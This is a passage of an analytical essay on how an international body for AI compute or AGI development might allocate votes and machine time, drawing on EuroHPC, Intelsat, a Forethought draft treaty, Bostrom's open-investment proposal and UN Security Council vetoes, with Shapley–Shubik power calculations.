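The Commission also has half the votes on a machine regardless of how much the EU pays for it. For a mid-range machine, the EU may pay no more than 35 percent of the cost.

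The Commission also has considerable control over the agenda. The Board appoints the Executive Director, who runs the staff and drafts the annual work programme, but it must choose from the Commission's list of candidates. It can dismiss the director or extend the director's term only if the Commission proposes it. The Statutes give the Commission this control, whereas the World Bank has an American president by tradition. A director who wants a second term has good reason to avoid proposals that the Commission dislikes, even those with broad support among the states.

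### How members divide a machine's time

The Board first selects a host, which may represent one country or a group. The host's government, or the group, must commit to paying whatever the EU does not. The EU's share of the computing time is proportional to its share of the cost, up to 50 percent for the largest machines and those designed for AI, and up to 35 percent for mid-range machines. The rest of the time goes to the host country or group. States in a group agree how to divide it, and according to the regulation's preamble, their contributions should determine their shares. Other states may join the group later if the Commission agrees, but their contributions do not reduce the EU's share.

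Suppose an AI machine with 10,000 chips costs €400 million to buy and run. The EU pays half, the host country pays €120 million, and two partner countries pay €60 million and €20 million. If all the chips ran all year, they would provide 87.6 million chip-hours. If the three countries divided their half by contribution, the result would be:

| Contributor | Payment (€ million) | Share of time (%) | Chip-hours a year (million) | Votes on tenders (%) |
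|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | 200 | 50 | 43.8 | 50 |
| Host country | 120 | 30 | 26.3 | 30 |
| Larger partner | 60 | 15 | 13.1 | 15 |
| Smaller partner | 20 | 5 | 4.4 | 5 |

The Commission and the host have 80 percent of the votes, enough to approve a tender together. Without the host, the others have only 70 percent, which is not enough, so the host has a veto and the two partners' votes can never change the result. If the host had paid €100 million and the partners €100 million between them, the Commission and the partners could have approved a tender without the host.

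The partners' weak voting position matters less than it would at the World Bank, because their machine time doesn't depend on these votes. The smaller partner could be outvoted on every Board decision and still have 4.4 million chip-hours a year for its own researchers.

### Who selects the projects

The Board sets the access rules for the EU's time. Each state can choose the projects for its own national share. Those projects must fit the purposes that the regulation allows for the whole machine, mainly publicly funded research, public services and innovation by smaller companies. A government with enough national time can therefore run a project without asking any other member.

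Projects that want the EU's time normally apply through open calls and go through peer review. Applicants can be anywhere in the EU or in a country associated with the relevant EU funding programmes, even if their country didn't help pay for the machine. Public bodies and smaller companies doing innovation work pay nothing, as do larger companies with research funded by those programmes. Other commercial users pay market prices and may use at most 20 percent of the EU's time. In the example, that is 8.8 million chip-hours, a tenth of the machine's total.

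A committee of independent experts helps design the calls, find reviewers and rank the proposals. The Board then approves the selected proposals. EuroHPC JU's *Documents* includes these decisions for the Regular Access call, published in July 2026, and the Extreme Scale call, published in November. The Statutes do not explicitly mention these approvals, so they presumably fall under the general rule that requires the Commission and 20 states. A government that disliked one laboratory's project would need the support of the Commission or 19 other states to defeat the decision, and defeating it might delay every other project it covers.

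Some users can get computing time without going through the open calls. The Board may set special rules for projects that are strategic for the EU, and in October 2026 it endorsed giving time in 2027 and 2028 to Destination Earth, an EU project to build a digital model of the planet. The Executive Director must also grant direct access when the EU considers a use essential for an emergency or for its security and defence. The Board sets the terms for this access in advance but does not have to vote on each case. This lets the Commission push some projects through, as well as block others.

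### Which countries get the time

Each host must give the Board an audit report and data on the machine's use every January, and the Board must monitor how much of the EU's time goes to each country and type of user. If the pattern looks unfair, the Board can move time between types of users or help countries whose applicants lack the skills to compete. There does not seem to be a published comparison of each country's AI computing time with its contributions, so it is unclear whether users in the countries that pay most also get most of the EU's time.

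The rules mostly determine the national shares, since a state that pays more gets more hours. Large contributors could also get more of the EU's share, even without political influence, because countries that spend heavily on supercomputers tend to have many researchers who know how to use them, and those researchers will probably submit more and better applications. A test for political influence would have to compare applications with similar review scores and see whether those from large contributors succeeded more often or got more of the hours they requested. The World Bank studies would have been much easier if the Bank had published comparable scores for rejected projects.

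### AI Gigafactories

The most powerful AI Factories can train mainly mid-sized models. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), the EU plans AI Gigafactories to train larger models, with at least three to four times as many advanced AI chips. Private companies would pay most of the cost. The EU may cover up to 17 percent of the investment in a gigafactory's computing equipment, or commit to buying computing time of the same value. One or more states must at least match the EU's contribution. The companies' consortium pays the rest of the investment and all the operating costs.

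Public access to a gigafactory is again proportional to public funding. If the EU paid 17 percent of the cost of a gigafactory with 100,000 chips, and the states together paid another 17 percent, each side would get computing time equivalent to 17,000 chips. The consortium would control the remaining time, equivalent to 66,000 chips, which is nearly twice the public share. The Board's votes on access would therefore cover about a sixth of the compute, compared with up to half on an AI Factory's machine.

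The amendment also changes who votes on access. All 39 member states can vote on access rules for the EU's time on ordinary EuroHPC machines, but only the 27 EU states can vote on the rules for gigafactories. The twelve non-EU members, including the United Kingdom and Canada, cannot vote on gigafactory access, although researchers in countries associated with the relevant programmes can still apply for it. The amendment removes the requirement that ordinary EuroHPC machines focus on civilian applications and lets the Board make special access rules for security projects.

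A consortium's lead company, called the coordinator, must have its headquarters in the EU and be controlled by people or companies established there. Foreign companies may join in other roles. Companies from outside the Participating States face restrictions or exclusion if their participation would harm the EU's security or autonomy, but normally not if their home country has signed a cooperation agreement. An American cloud company could therefore supply chips or money to a gigafactory but could not lead its consortium.

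Each gigafactory also has a public oversight body, made up of the Commission and the states that helped pay for it. The consortium needs this body's approval to give access to foreign users who might raise security concerns, to change the gigafactory's ownership or control, or to significantly change its purpose. It does not need approval to sell time to an ordinary European customer. The governments' main power over the private share is therefore to block foreign users and new owners, and they cannot use it to get their own projects onto the machine.

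In Board decisions about this oversight body, the Commission has half the votes, although the EU pays at most 17 percent of the investment. If only one state contributes, it has the other half, and each can block the other.

All the national delegations voted for the amendment, according to the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026), and it took effect on 20 January 2026. EuroHPC's Board has since adopted a model agreement for buying gigafactories jointly with states, and EuroHPC JU published it in June. The *Tender Specifications* (2026) for prospective consortia followed in August. The Board does not appear to have selected a consortium by late November.

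### The Board's rules in the example body

A supplies half the compute in the example body, so it is the natural member to take the Commission's role. It would have 50 percent of the votes, and B to G would share the rest.

If B to G had equal votes, as states do on EuroHPC's access rules, a project would need A and any three of the others. Under EuroHPC's rule for a single machine, B to G would have votes in proportion to their contributions, and a project would need 75 percent of the total vote. A could then pass a project with B and any one of C, D or E. Without B, A would need C, D and E, plus either F or G.

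| Member | Contribution (%) | Shapley–Shubik, equal votes for B to G | Shapley–Shubik, votes by contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 57.1 | 50.0 |
| B | 20 | 7.1 | 26.7 |
| C | 10 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| D | 8 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| E | 6 | 7.1 | 6.7 |
| F | 4 | 7.1 | 1.7 |
| G | 2 | 7.1 | 1.7 |

A has a veto under both rules. With equal votes, B needs three allies to block A's laboratory from using the common time. With votes by contribution, B needs only one of C, D and E, or F and G together. B does much better than under weighted votes and a simple majority, where its index was 2.4 percent, but A can still keep B's laboratories off the common machines indefinitely.

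That would be a serious objection for B, because A has its own AI laboratories and, with half the votes, could protect them from competition. The Commission has its own priorities, but it does not run an AI laboratory that competes with those of France or Germany.

The body could instead create an eighth seat for a neutral fund and give that seat half the votes. If the seven states split the other half equally, a project would need the fund and any four states, so neither A nor B could block it alone. But A and B, which supply 70 percent of the compute, would have to hand much of it to the fund and accept its decisions. They would probably fight hard over who ran the fund.

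### Leaving each member part of its own compute

EuroHPC's division of computing time may be easier to copy than its voting rules. If each member of the example body kept half of its own compute and gave the other half to a common pool, A would keep 25 percent of the total compute, B would keep 10 percent and G would keep 1 percent. The members would vote only on the pooled half.

This would reduce how much members lose when they are outvoted. When a majority shared out the whole pool equally, A supplied 50 points and received only 14.3. If members shared only the common half equally, each would receive 7.1 points from it, and A would have 32.1 in total. A's loss from belonging would halve, from 35.7 points to 17.9, and B's would fall from 5.7 to 2.9. Even if the other members gave A no common time, A would keep 25 points, so fewer members would need a veto to feel safe.

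Drafters could also let members keep a different fraction. If members kept 80 percent, the large suppliers would have little to fear from equal votes, but only 20 percent would be left in the common pool for everyone else. Countries without chips would lose most from a high fraction because they would have no national share. EuroHPC now allows states to voluntarily lend some of their hours to the EU's share, mainly for start-ups and smaller companies.

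Dividing the pool also does nothing to limit dangerous training. A member that controls half its own machines can train whatever it likes on them without a vote. A body meant to cap the largest training runs would need authority over the national shares as well, and its members would then have the same reasons to demand vetoes as before the split. EuroHPC's arrangement suits a body meant to widen access to compute, because a project that one member dislikes can run on another member's share of computing time without doing the first member much harm.

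### Conditions that a global body would lack

EU law governs EuroHPC's agreements with hosts, and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes. If the host in the earlier example refused to run other countries' projects in the EU's share, EuroHPC could take it to the Court, whose judgments EU governments normally obey. A global body could write arbitration into its treaty, but it would have no comparable way to make a great power restore access. Members might need to spread the common compute over several countries so that no host could withdraw all of it, though this would make the largest training runs harder.

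The EU may also contribute up to €4.1 billion to EuroHPC from its main research and digital programmes, provided that the states at least match it. The Commission can reduce or suspend payments if they do not. A poorer state can get half of a large machine paid for from a common budget, which makes the Commission's veto easier to accept. No global institution has a comparable budget for compute. If A supplied the money instead, the other members would depend on A's legislature to keep paying.

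EuroHPC has no members in the position of A and B. The United States and China are not members, and a new member must be an EU country or have joined the relevant EU funding programmes. The Board may give computing time to users from other countries if this is in the EU's interests. Members compete, for example to host the next machine, but few expect another member to use its computing time against them militarily. The gigafactory rules are much stricter towards outside companies, with limits on ownership and prior approval for sensitive foreign users. In the example body, A and B would each want similar protection against the other's laboratories, but both would be voting on the rules.

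## Intelsat and the proposal for a US-majority AGI project

The European Commission has half the votes at EuroHPC, so it always needs support from at least some of the states. Intelsat, the organisation that ran the first global satellite system, gave the United States well over half the votes but required it to find allies for the most important decisions. Forethought has proposed an international project, modelled on Intelsat, to build very capable AI, in which the United States would again have a majority.

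### Votes by telephone traffic

Intelsat began in August 1964, when the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed interim agreements. It launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered the whole world by 1969, in time to broadcast the Moon landing. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States had the money and technology to build the system alone but wanted partners, mainly because a shared system would be a better propaganda victory over the Soviet Union. It also needed other countries to accept ground stations and reserve radio frequencies. American officials kept the negotiations away from the UN, where they expected poorer countries to insist on equal votes.

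Each member's votes equalled its quota, which was also its share of the costs and ownership of the satellites. Negotiators based the first quotas on expected use, which they estimated from international telephone traffic. They also counted long-distance domestic calls, which raised the American figure because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico. The annex to the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966) lists quotas of 61 percent for the United States, 8.4 for the United Kingdom, 6.1 each for France and West Germany, 3.75 for Canada, 2.75 for Australia and 2 for Japan. Twelve smaller European signatories shared the other 9.9 percent.

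Later members could take a combined 17 percent at most, and the founders' quotas would shrink in proportion. At that limit, the United States' quota would fall from 61 percent to 50.6 percent. Ordinary decisions needed a simple majority of the votes cast, so the United States could always pass them alone.

### Which allies the United States needed

Fourteen kinds of decision, including the type of satellite, budgets, charges, large contracts, launches and the rules of procedure, had a stricter rule. The votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's votes by at least 12.5, which at first meant 73.5 votes. The other members had only 39 votes between them, so the United States could veto these decisions, but it needed at least 12.5 votes from other members to pass them.

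If the governing committee could not agree within 60 days on a satellite type, budget, contract or launch, the margin fell to 8.5. This exception covered only the first satellites, until they achieved global coverage.

| Allies voting with the United States | Their votes | Enough at 12.5? | Enough at 8.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 8.4 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
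| France and West Germany | 12.2 | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom and France | 14.5 | Yes | Yes |
| Canada, Australia, Japan and France | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

The United States had insisted on including Canada, Australia and Japan in the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. The three countries' combined 8.5 votes were exactly what the United States needed after a 60-day delay, so with their support it could launch the first satellites even if every European member objected.

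Under the 12.5 rule, the three allies were four votes short. The United Kingdom, France or West Germany could each make up the difference, and so could Italy and Switzerland together. The European members had 30.5 votes, enough to block a key decision if they voted together, but not if any of the three largest voted differently. Forethought notes that the United Kingdom had secured the freedom for European countries to vote separately.

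Europe was also likely to lose the blocking power it had in 1964 as more countries joined, and the founders intended to expand the membership. Once new members outside Europe held about 4.4 percent of the votes, they could combine with Canada, Australia and Japan to supply the required 12.5 percent without any European votes. In practice, members settled most questions without a formal vote.

### Comsat as voter and manager

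The United States also had considerable control over the agenda through the Communications Satellite Corporation, or Comsat, a private company that Congress set up in 1962. Telephone and telegraph companies could hold half its shares and the general public the other half, and the US president appointed three of its 15 directors. Comsat represented the United States on Intelsat's committee and cast the country's 61 votes. It also managed the system for all the members.

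As manager, Comsat drafted the budgets, recommended the type of satellite and normally chose the contractors. The committee had to approve Comsat's fee and any contract above $500,000, and both approvals required the extra 12.5 votes. The allies could therefore reject Comsat's proposals but were poorly placed to prepare better ones.

Contracts were supposed to go to the best bid. Comsat and the committee would try to spread the work among members in proportion to their quotas only if bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery time. Few foreign companies could match American ones in the 1960s, so the quotas made little difference to the largest contracts. Comsat had ordered the first satellite from Hughes Aircraft before governments signed the agreements. Hughes and TRW, another American company, were the main contractors for the next three types, though European firms worked on some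 of them as subcontractors.

European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but they lacked the technology. Until 1979 they had no working rocket that could reach geostationary orbit, the high orbit that Intelsat's satellites used, and from 1965 the US government prohibited American launches of competing communications satellites. They probably accepted a US majority more because their alternatives were weak than because of any feature of the voting rule.

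### From 61 percent to a cap of 40

The European governments accepted these terms in return for a promise to renegotiate them. The resulting permanent agreement took effect in February 1973. The United Nations' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981) based votes on actual use of the satellites, mainly for international traffic, but capped any one governor's share at 40 percent. The other governors split any excess equally. If the United States accounted for half the use and the board had 20 other governors, each of them would gain half a percentage point.

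The permanent agreement ended both the United States' majority and its veto. Important decisions could now pass with the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three of the governors, whatever their share of the votes. With 40 percent of the votes, the United States could block the first route alone, but it needed three other governors to block the second.

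Comsat's management contract ran for six more years, until an international staff took over in 1979. Intelsat put contracts out to open international tender, and when bids were equally good, it now aimed to encourage worldwide competition instead of matching the quotas.

Basing voting power on use would be riskier in a compute body than it was in Intelsat. Intelsat charged all users of a given service the same rates, so a country did not have to win a vote to make more calls. If members of a compute body voted on who got machine time, those who won the first votes would use more of it, gain voting power in the next period and find it easier to win again.

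### Forethought's draft treaty

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the early Intelsat rules to a project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI as one or more systems that can perform essentially every economically useful human task more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. Many other definitions set a lower bar. If members disagreed about whether AGI had been reached, an expert committee would decide.

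The project would have nine founders. Five are the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany would join them because they are important to the chip supply chain. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than would otherwise happen. Members would promise not to train frontier models for AI research outside the project.

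Votes would follow equity, meaning shares in the project and its profits:

| Holder | Equity (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 52 |
| The eight other founders together | 15 |
| States in good standing | 10 |
| Later buyers | 23 |

States outside the project would share 10 points if they are in good standing, meaning they have not attacked members or trained very large models without permission. They would split half of these points equally and half by population. Other governments, including China's, could buy the remaining 23 points in stages. Companies could also buy them but would have no votes.

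Most decisions would need a simple majority, which the United States has alone. Major decisions would need two thirds of the votes. The draft treaty's list of major decisions covers:

- which company develops the AI
- limits on the document that sets out how the AI should behave, for example to prevent it from being loyal to one country
- when to deploy a model or release its weights, the learned numbers that anyone would need to run it
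- whether to transfer intellectual property to companies
- whether to exclude a willing member, and which outside states are in good standing
- treaty amendments and enforcement

A separate clause requires the same majority for the project's safety policy.

### What 52 percent could decide

The list of major decisions omits the one most relevant to allocating compute, the approval of members' own training runs. A member would need the project's permission for any run above 10²⁷ FLOP, about 50 times Belfield's estimate for GPT-4, and would have to accept oversight to ensure that the model could not meaningfully automate AI research. Because permission is not a major decision, the United States could approve an American company's run or block a British company's, even if every other member disagreed. The United States could presumably also change the threshold, since the draft lets the project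 adjust it over time.

The list also omits budgets and the division of the project's own machines between uses such as safety tests and training. Intelsat's interim rules put budgets, large contracts and rules of procedure under the 12.5 margin. With 52 percent at the new project, the United States would therefore have more freedom over money than it had with 61 percent at Intelsat.

Enforcement is on the list of decisions that need a two-thirds majority, but this requirement would protect the United States more than the other members. If the United States trained a model without permission, the others could never penalise it, because together they have only 48 percent of the votes. If another member did so, the United States could penalise it with the support of members holding another 14.7 percent of the votes.

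The draft admits any state that will pay and obey the rules unless two thirds of the votes exclude it, so the United States could not keep China out on its own. It might still do so through the timing or price of share sales, which the draft does not make a major decision. Even if China bought all 23 points, it could not block a major decision alone, because the nine founders have 67 percent, just over two thirds.

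That margin is so small that the founders would need to be nearly unanimous if nobody else supported them. The eight smaller founders would average 1.9 points each, and losing 0.4 points would bring the total below two thirds. Any founder with an average share could then block a major decision until the United States found votes elsewhere.

### When 52 percent becomes two thirds

The United States might not need those votes. The draft sets voting power in proportion to equity but does not specify how to treat non-voting equity. If companies bought all 23 points and the project counted only voting equity, the United States would have 52 of 77 points, or 67.5 percent.

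| Equity that counts | US share of votes (%) | Further points needed for two thirds |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 points | 52.0 | 14.7 |
| 77 points, without the companies' 23 | 67.5 | None |
| 67 points, also without the 10 for states in good standing | 77.6 | None |

The last row is possible because the draft does not clearly give votes to states in good standing. It lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and these states are not members. Board seats go to countries with more than 1 percent of the investment, but states in good standing would receive their equity for free.

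The problem disappears once governments buy more than one of the 23 points if the 10 points carry votes, or more than 11 if they don't. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost about $1 trillion by the end of the decade. If everyone except the states with free equity paid for such a run in proportion to their shares, the 23 points would cost about $256 billion. A few very large technology companies might be more willing to pay that than most finance ministries. The same arithmetic applies on the project's first day, before anyone has bought any of the 23 points, unless unsold equity counts in the total.

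With 67.5 percent, the United States could choose the company, deploy the model and amend the treaty without any ally. But counting all 100 points also has a drawback. If companies held 23 of them, their shares would in effect always count as votes against major decisions, and members with just over 10 points between them could block any such decision.

The proposal's summary includes a safeguard that the treaty text lacks. Major decisions would need the agreement of two thirds of the founders as well as two thirds of the votes, so both membership and money would count. The United States would then need five other founders to pass a major decision, however the project counted equity, and any four founders could block one. The omission from the treaty text may be an oversight in an informal draft, but without the safeguard the US majority might have no limits.

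Intelsat's old formula would also close the gap. If the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by 12.5 percentage points, a United States with 67.5 percent of the votes would need a total of 80 percent to pass a decision. The United States would always need allies, no matter how many shares companies bought.

### Two more points in the example body

In the seven-member example body, A has 50 percent of the votes and needs one partner to reach a simple majority. If B gives A two percentage points, leaving A with 52 percent and B with 18, A can pass every project alone and its Shapley–Shubik index rises from 85.7 to 100 percent.

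| Member | A has 50, simple majority | A has 52, simple majority | A has 52, two thirds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85.7 | 100 | 64.8 |
| B | 2.4 | 0 | 14.8 |
| C | 2.4 | 0 | 8.1 |
| D | 2.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| E | 2.4 | 0 | 4.8 |
| F | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 |
| G | 2.4 | 0 | 1.4 |

If A's share rises from 50 to 52 percent, A no longer needs a vote from another member, so the other members lose their only bargaining power. Any share above 50 percent would have the same effect. Negotiators might easily dismiss the two-point difference as negligible, and A would have an incentive to encourage them to do so.

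Under a two-thirds rule, A still has a veto but needs partners again. It can pass a project with B alone, or with C and either D or E. B can't stop A's laboratory without help, and it can't get its own project approved if A objects. The list of decisions that need two thirds therefore matters more to the smaller members than their exact share of the votes, and A would try to keep that list short.

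### Why Forethought accepts a US majority

Forethought proposes a US majority mainly because it thinks the United States would reject a smaller share, and that the likely alternative is a public or private AGI project under American control. A majority would also let the project act quickly. By joining, the United States would get help with costs, access to foreign researchers and a more secure supply of chips. Its allies could press it to join by threatening to withhold chipmaking equipment or to restrict access to their markets.

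Fifteen percent may be too little for the other founders, because the United States depends heavily on Dutch chipmaking machines and on chips made in Taiwan. It did not depend on its allies' technology for satellites. Forethought acknowledges that allies have more bargaining power now and might hold out for better terms. Taiwan would not be a founder, however, because Forethought wants to make it easier for China to join.

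A promise to renegotiate later would also help US allies less than it did in 1964. Forethought proposes permanent rules within five years after AGI is developed or in 2045, whichever comes first. European governments could wait at Intelsat because everyone expected the American lead to shrink. If AGI greatly increased the lead of the country that controlled it, the allies would negotiate when they had the least to offer. They would do better to settle the permanent rules at the start.

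The author presents the proposal as unfinished and calls its specifics "almost certainly off-base". The author also admits that the list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, and considers the project only tentatively desirable, partly because it could make decisions slowly and concentrate power. In a footnote, Forethought adds that the author has become more hesitant since the first draft. The author now thinks it more likely that AI research by AI will speed up progress only modestly, and that companies will solve alignment for commercial reasons.

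### Switches, keys and machines abroad

Because allies could not outvote the United States, Forethought would give them physical means to stop it from taking over the project. Half the data centres would be in other founding countries, every founder would have access to kill switches, and the founders would divide encrypted copies of the model weights between them. Of these measures, the draft treaty includes only the split of data centres. It puts half the compute in the United States and half in "a Founding Member country or countries". The United States is also a founding member, so all the compute could legally be in the United States.

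Placing half the compute abroad would limit what the United States could seize, but the country would still keep the half at home. With that half, it could run a finished model and probably train another one more slowly. The host countries could also shut down their half of the project in a dispute, a power that their votes do not give them.

A kill switch is more drastic. If any founder could use it alone, New Zealand would have a practical veto over everything the project did, including decisions that needed only a simple majority. The philosopher Nick Bostrom describes a more flexible design. Under the scheme in Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, each of *M* countries would have a cryptographic key and regularly send a signed message to the data centres, which would run only while they received at least *N* messages. To stop them,

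*M* − *N* + 1

countries would have to withhold their messages. With eight foreign founders and *N* set at three, six would have to do so. Each country has equal weight in this system, whatever its equity.

The machines stop if members send no signal, so a cyberattack on the members' communications could also halt the machines. A government with soldiers at the data centre might have time to replace the controls. Members would also hesitate to use the switch, because they might depend on the same machines for their hospitals, banks and defence.

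Forethought thinks the United States might plausibly refuse kill switches. As a milder alternative, it suggests that each founder own some of the chips and be able to destroy only its own. This would protect the allies less. If founders owned chips in proportion to their equity, an average smaller founder could destroy less than 2 percent of the total.

Divided weights would work somewhat like a vote that mathematics enforces. Under the proposal, decrypting a model would take two thirds of the founders, or six of nine. Forethought suggests Shamir's secret sharing, a method that hides a key *s* in a polynomial with random coefficients:

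*f*(*x*) = *s* + *a*₁*x* + *a*₂*x*² + … + *a*₅*x*⁵

Each founder receives one point on the curve. Six points determine the polynomial and therefore *s*, its value at zero, while five give no information about *s*. The United States would need five partners to recover the key, just as under the missing founders' rule. But six of the other founders could recover it without the United States, even though the United States has a veto in the formal votes.

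Secret sharing protects a stored model better than one in daily use, because the weights normally have to be decrypted when the model runs. Whoever controls the data centre might copy them then, or during training, before there is a finished model to encrypt. Forethought proposes secret sharing only if it is technically feasible.

All three checks would let allies stop a model, but not get their own project approved or obtain machine time. They would also be hard to reserve for emergencies, because a government that can turn off a data centre has influence over every decision it cares about, including those it would lose in a vote. Effective switches might therefore slow the project and move it closer to decision by consensus, which would weaken one of the main reasons for giving the United States a majority.

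### Shares in a company instead of votes in a treaty

Bostrom proposes open global investment instead of a new intergovernmental body. One or more companies would develop AGI, and people, funds and governments around the world could buy shares in them. The host government, probably the United States, would regulate the companies but promise not to nationalise them or force foreign shareholders to sell. Bostrom argues that property law is better tested than any new treaty, that governments would not have to provide huge sums, and that influential people would defend the arrangement because they had invested in it.

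Foreign governments could buy voting shares, regulate the company's products at home or, as a last resort, seize its data centres on their territory. Bostrom suggests that any one country might hold up to about 20 percent of the shares. Its portion of the votes could be larger, because shares could come in classes with 1, 10 or 1,000 votes each. If 1 percent of the shares had 1,000 votes each and the rest had one, the holders of that 1 percent would have 91 percent of the votes. The numbers of votes per class are illustrative, and Bostrom would prefer to distribute votes widely, but a limit on ownership would need a matching limit on votes.

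A model would need the support of both the company and its host government, so each would have a kind of veto. Foreign shareholders would have neither veto unless they could control the company. American security rules can also restrict foreign investors' voting rights, and companies rarely ask shareholders to approve individual projects. A government might own 10 percent of the company and still have no say over who used the company's machines. Forethought's project would at least give the other founders a formal vote on major decisions.

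Bostrom defends the model as fair by comparing it with a national American project, which would exclude 95.8 percent of the world's people. On the Gini index, where 0 is complete equality and 1 complete inequality, Bostrom estimates that world share ownership scores roughly 0.90 to 0.92, while a project owned only by Americans, in equal shares, would score 0.96. The comparison does not cover a project like Forethought's, which gives poor countries some equity for free. People without savings could not buy shares and so would get no votes, though Bostrom suggests that governments and charities could buy shares for them.

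In a later version of the paper, Bostrom describes open global investment as basically the status quo and does not claim great confidence in it. It is easy to start because investors can already buy shares in several companies that develop AI or supply the chips, but it also leaves control mostly where it is now. Bostrom concedes that the chance to invest would not currently persuade America's rivals to abandon their own projects. A rival that feared exclusion from AGI would want a way to stop the other side's training runs, and neither a minority stake in a company nor 23 percent of the votes in Forethought's proposed project would provide one.

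## Permanent seats at the UN Security Council and the IAEA

The United States, China, Russia, France and the United Kingdom each have a veto at the UN Security Council, whose decisions can bind every UN member. A power that wanted to stop a rival's training runs would probably ask for a similar veto. At the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which promotes civilian nuclear technology and inspects nuclear sites, the leading states have regular seats on the Board but only one vote each, with no veto.

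### Nine votes and no veto

The Security Council has five permanent members and ten that the General Assembly elects for two-year terms. Each member has one vote. Article 27 of the UN Charter, which appears in the United Nations' *Voting System*, requires nine votes for every decision. On matters of substance, the nine must include "the concurring votes of the permanent members".

In practice, only a vote against by a permanent member is a veto. An abstention does not block a draft, although the rule, read literally, requires all five to vote yes. In January 2020 the Council adopted a resolution on aid deliveries to Syria even though four permanent members abstained, according to SCProcedure, a website on the Council's rules. A vote against counts as a veto only if the draft has nine votes in favour, since it would otherwise fail anyway. Any seven members can therefore defeat a draft by abstaining,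 even if none of them is permanent.

Procedural decisions also need nine votes, but no member can veto them, as Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* explains. On 25 February 2022, Russia vetoed a draft deploring its invasion of Ukraine. Two days later the Council voted 11 to 1 to call an emergency session of the General Assembly, and Russia could not veto the decision. A permanent member can therefore defeat a text but has much less power to keep a subject off the agenda. However, the great powers declared in 1945 that they could also veto the decision on whether a matter was procedural. They have rarely used that power, but a compute treaty with vetoes would need a clear list of procedural matters.

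Article 27 also requires a party to a dispute to abstain from votes on settling it peacefully. Argentina did so in 1960 over Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann, but members have mostly ignored the rule since. A similar rule in a compute body could stop A from voting on whether its own laboratory had cheated. Someone would still have to decide when A was an interested party, and A would want a veto over that decision too.

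### Why the founders agreed

At the League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, any member of its Council could block action, and the United States never joined. The major powers thought limiting the veto to themselves would avoid the League's gridlock and keep all of them in the organisation, according to Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026). They also wanted to be able to stop enforcement that might involve their own armed forces.

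Smaller states objected that the veto violated sovereign equality, and some warned that a fixed list of permanent members would become outdated. The American senator Tom Connally told them that they could defeat the veto only by tearing up the Charter, then tore up his copy of the draft. According to Forethought, the other states did secure the supermajority requirement by insisting on it.

A and B could make the same threat while negotiating a compute treaty, because the other five members of the example body would have only 30 percent of the pool without them. Once granted, the veto would be very hard to remove. Amending the UN Charter requires ratification by two thirds of UN members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States would lose its veto at the IMF if its share of the votes fell far enough, but France and the United Kingdom would keep theirs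 at the Council however much their power declined.

### How much power the veto gives

An elected member is decisive only if it joins a coalition after all five permanent members and exactly three of the other nine elected ones. There are 84 ways to choose those three. The eight members ahead of it can join in 8! orders (8 × 7 × 6 and so on down to 1), and the six behind it in 6!. Its Shapley–Shubik index is therefore

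84 × 8! × 6! / 15! = 0.00186

or 0.19 percent. The ten elected members together have 1.9 percent, which leaves 19.6 percent for each permanent member, about 105 times as much as for an elected one. The Banzhaf index gives a ratio of only ten to one, because a permanent member is decisive in 848 combinations of the other members' votes and an elected one in 84.

Enlarging the Council barely changed the permanent members' voting power. Until 1965 the Council had six elected members and needed seven votes for a decision, and by the same method each permanent member had 19.7 percent of the voting power. Adding four elected seats reduced that share by about a tenth of a percentage point. A state with a veto in a compute body would therefore lose little power by agreeing to extra seats without vetoes.

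These figures assume that every member votes yes or no, so they understate the elected members' power when permanent members abstain. If China and Russia are certain to abstain, the United States, the United Kingdom and France need the votes of six elected members, and each elected member's index rises to 2.0 percent, more than ten times its earlier value. *Resolution passed by minimum number of affirmative votes* (Sievers and Daws, 2015) describes such a case, in which a resolution on small arms passed with exactly nine votes while China, Russia and four elected members abstained. Any of the six elected members in favour could have defeated it by abstaining too.

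In the example body, a similar rule would require five of seven votes and give A and B a veto each. C, for instance, would be decisive only if it joined after A, B and exactly two of the other four members, which happens in 288 of the 5,040 possible orders.

| Member | Five of seven votes, no vetoes | Five of seven, with vetoes for A and B | Weighted votes, 85% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 14.3 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
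| B | 14.3 | 35.7 | 35.2 |
| C | 14.3 | 5.7 | 11.9 |
| D | 14.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| E | 14.3 | 5.7 | 6.9 |
| F | 14.3 | 5.7 | 1.9 |
| G | 14.3 | 5.7 | 1.9 |

Written vetoes give A and B almost the same power as an 85 percent threshold does, but among the small members, F and G gain power at C's expense. Any three of C to G could also block a project that A and B both wanted. Of the 128 combinations of votes, 16 would approve a project, compared with 29 without the vetoes.

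### The record of vetoes

The table comes from SCProcedure's *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026) and covers vetoes up to 7 April 2026. China's total includes one veto that the Republic of China (Taiwan) cast before it lost the seat in 1971.

| Member | All vetoes | On applications to join the UN | Since 1990 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union or Russia | 156 | 51 | 42 |
| United States | 94 | 7 | 27 |
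| United Kingdom | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| China | 22 | 2 | 19 |
| France | 18 | 0 | 0 |

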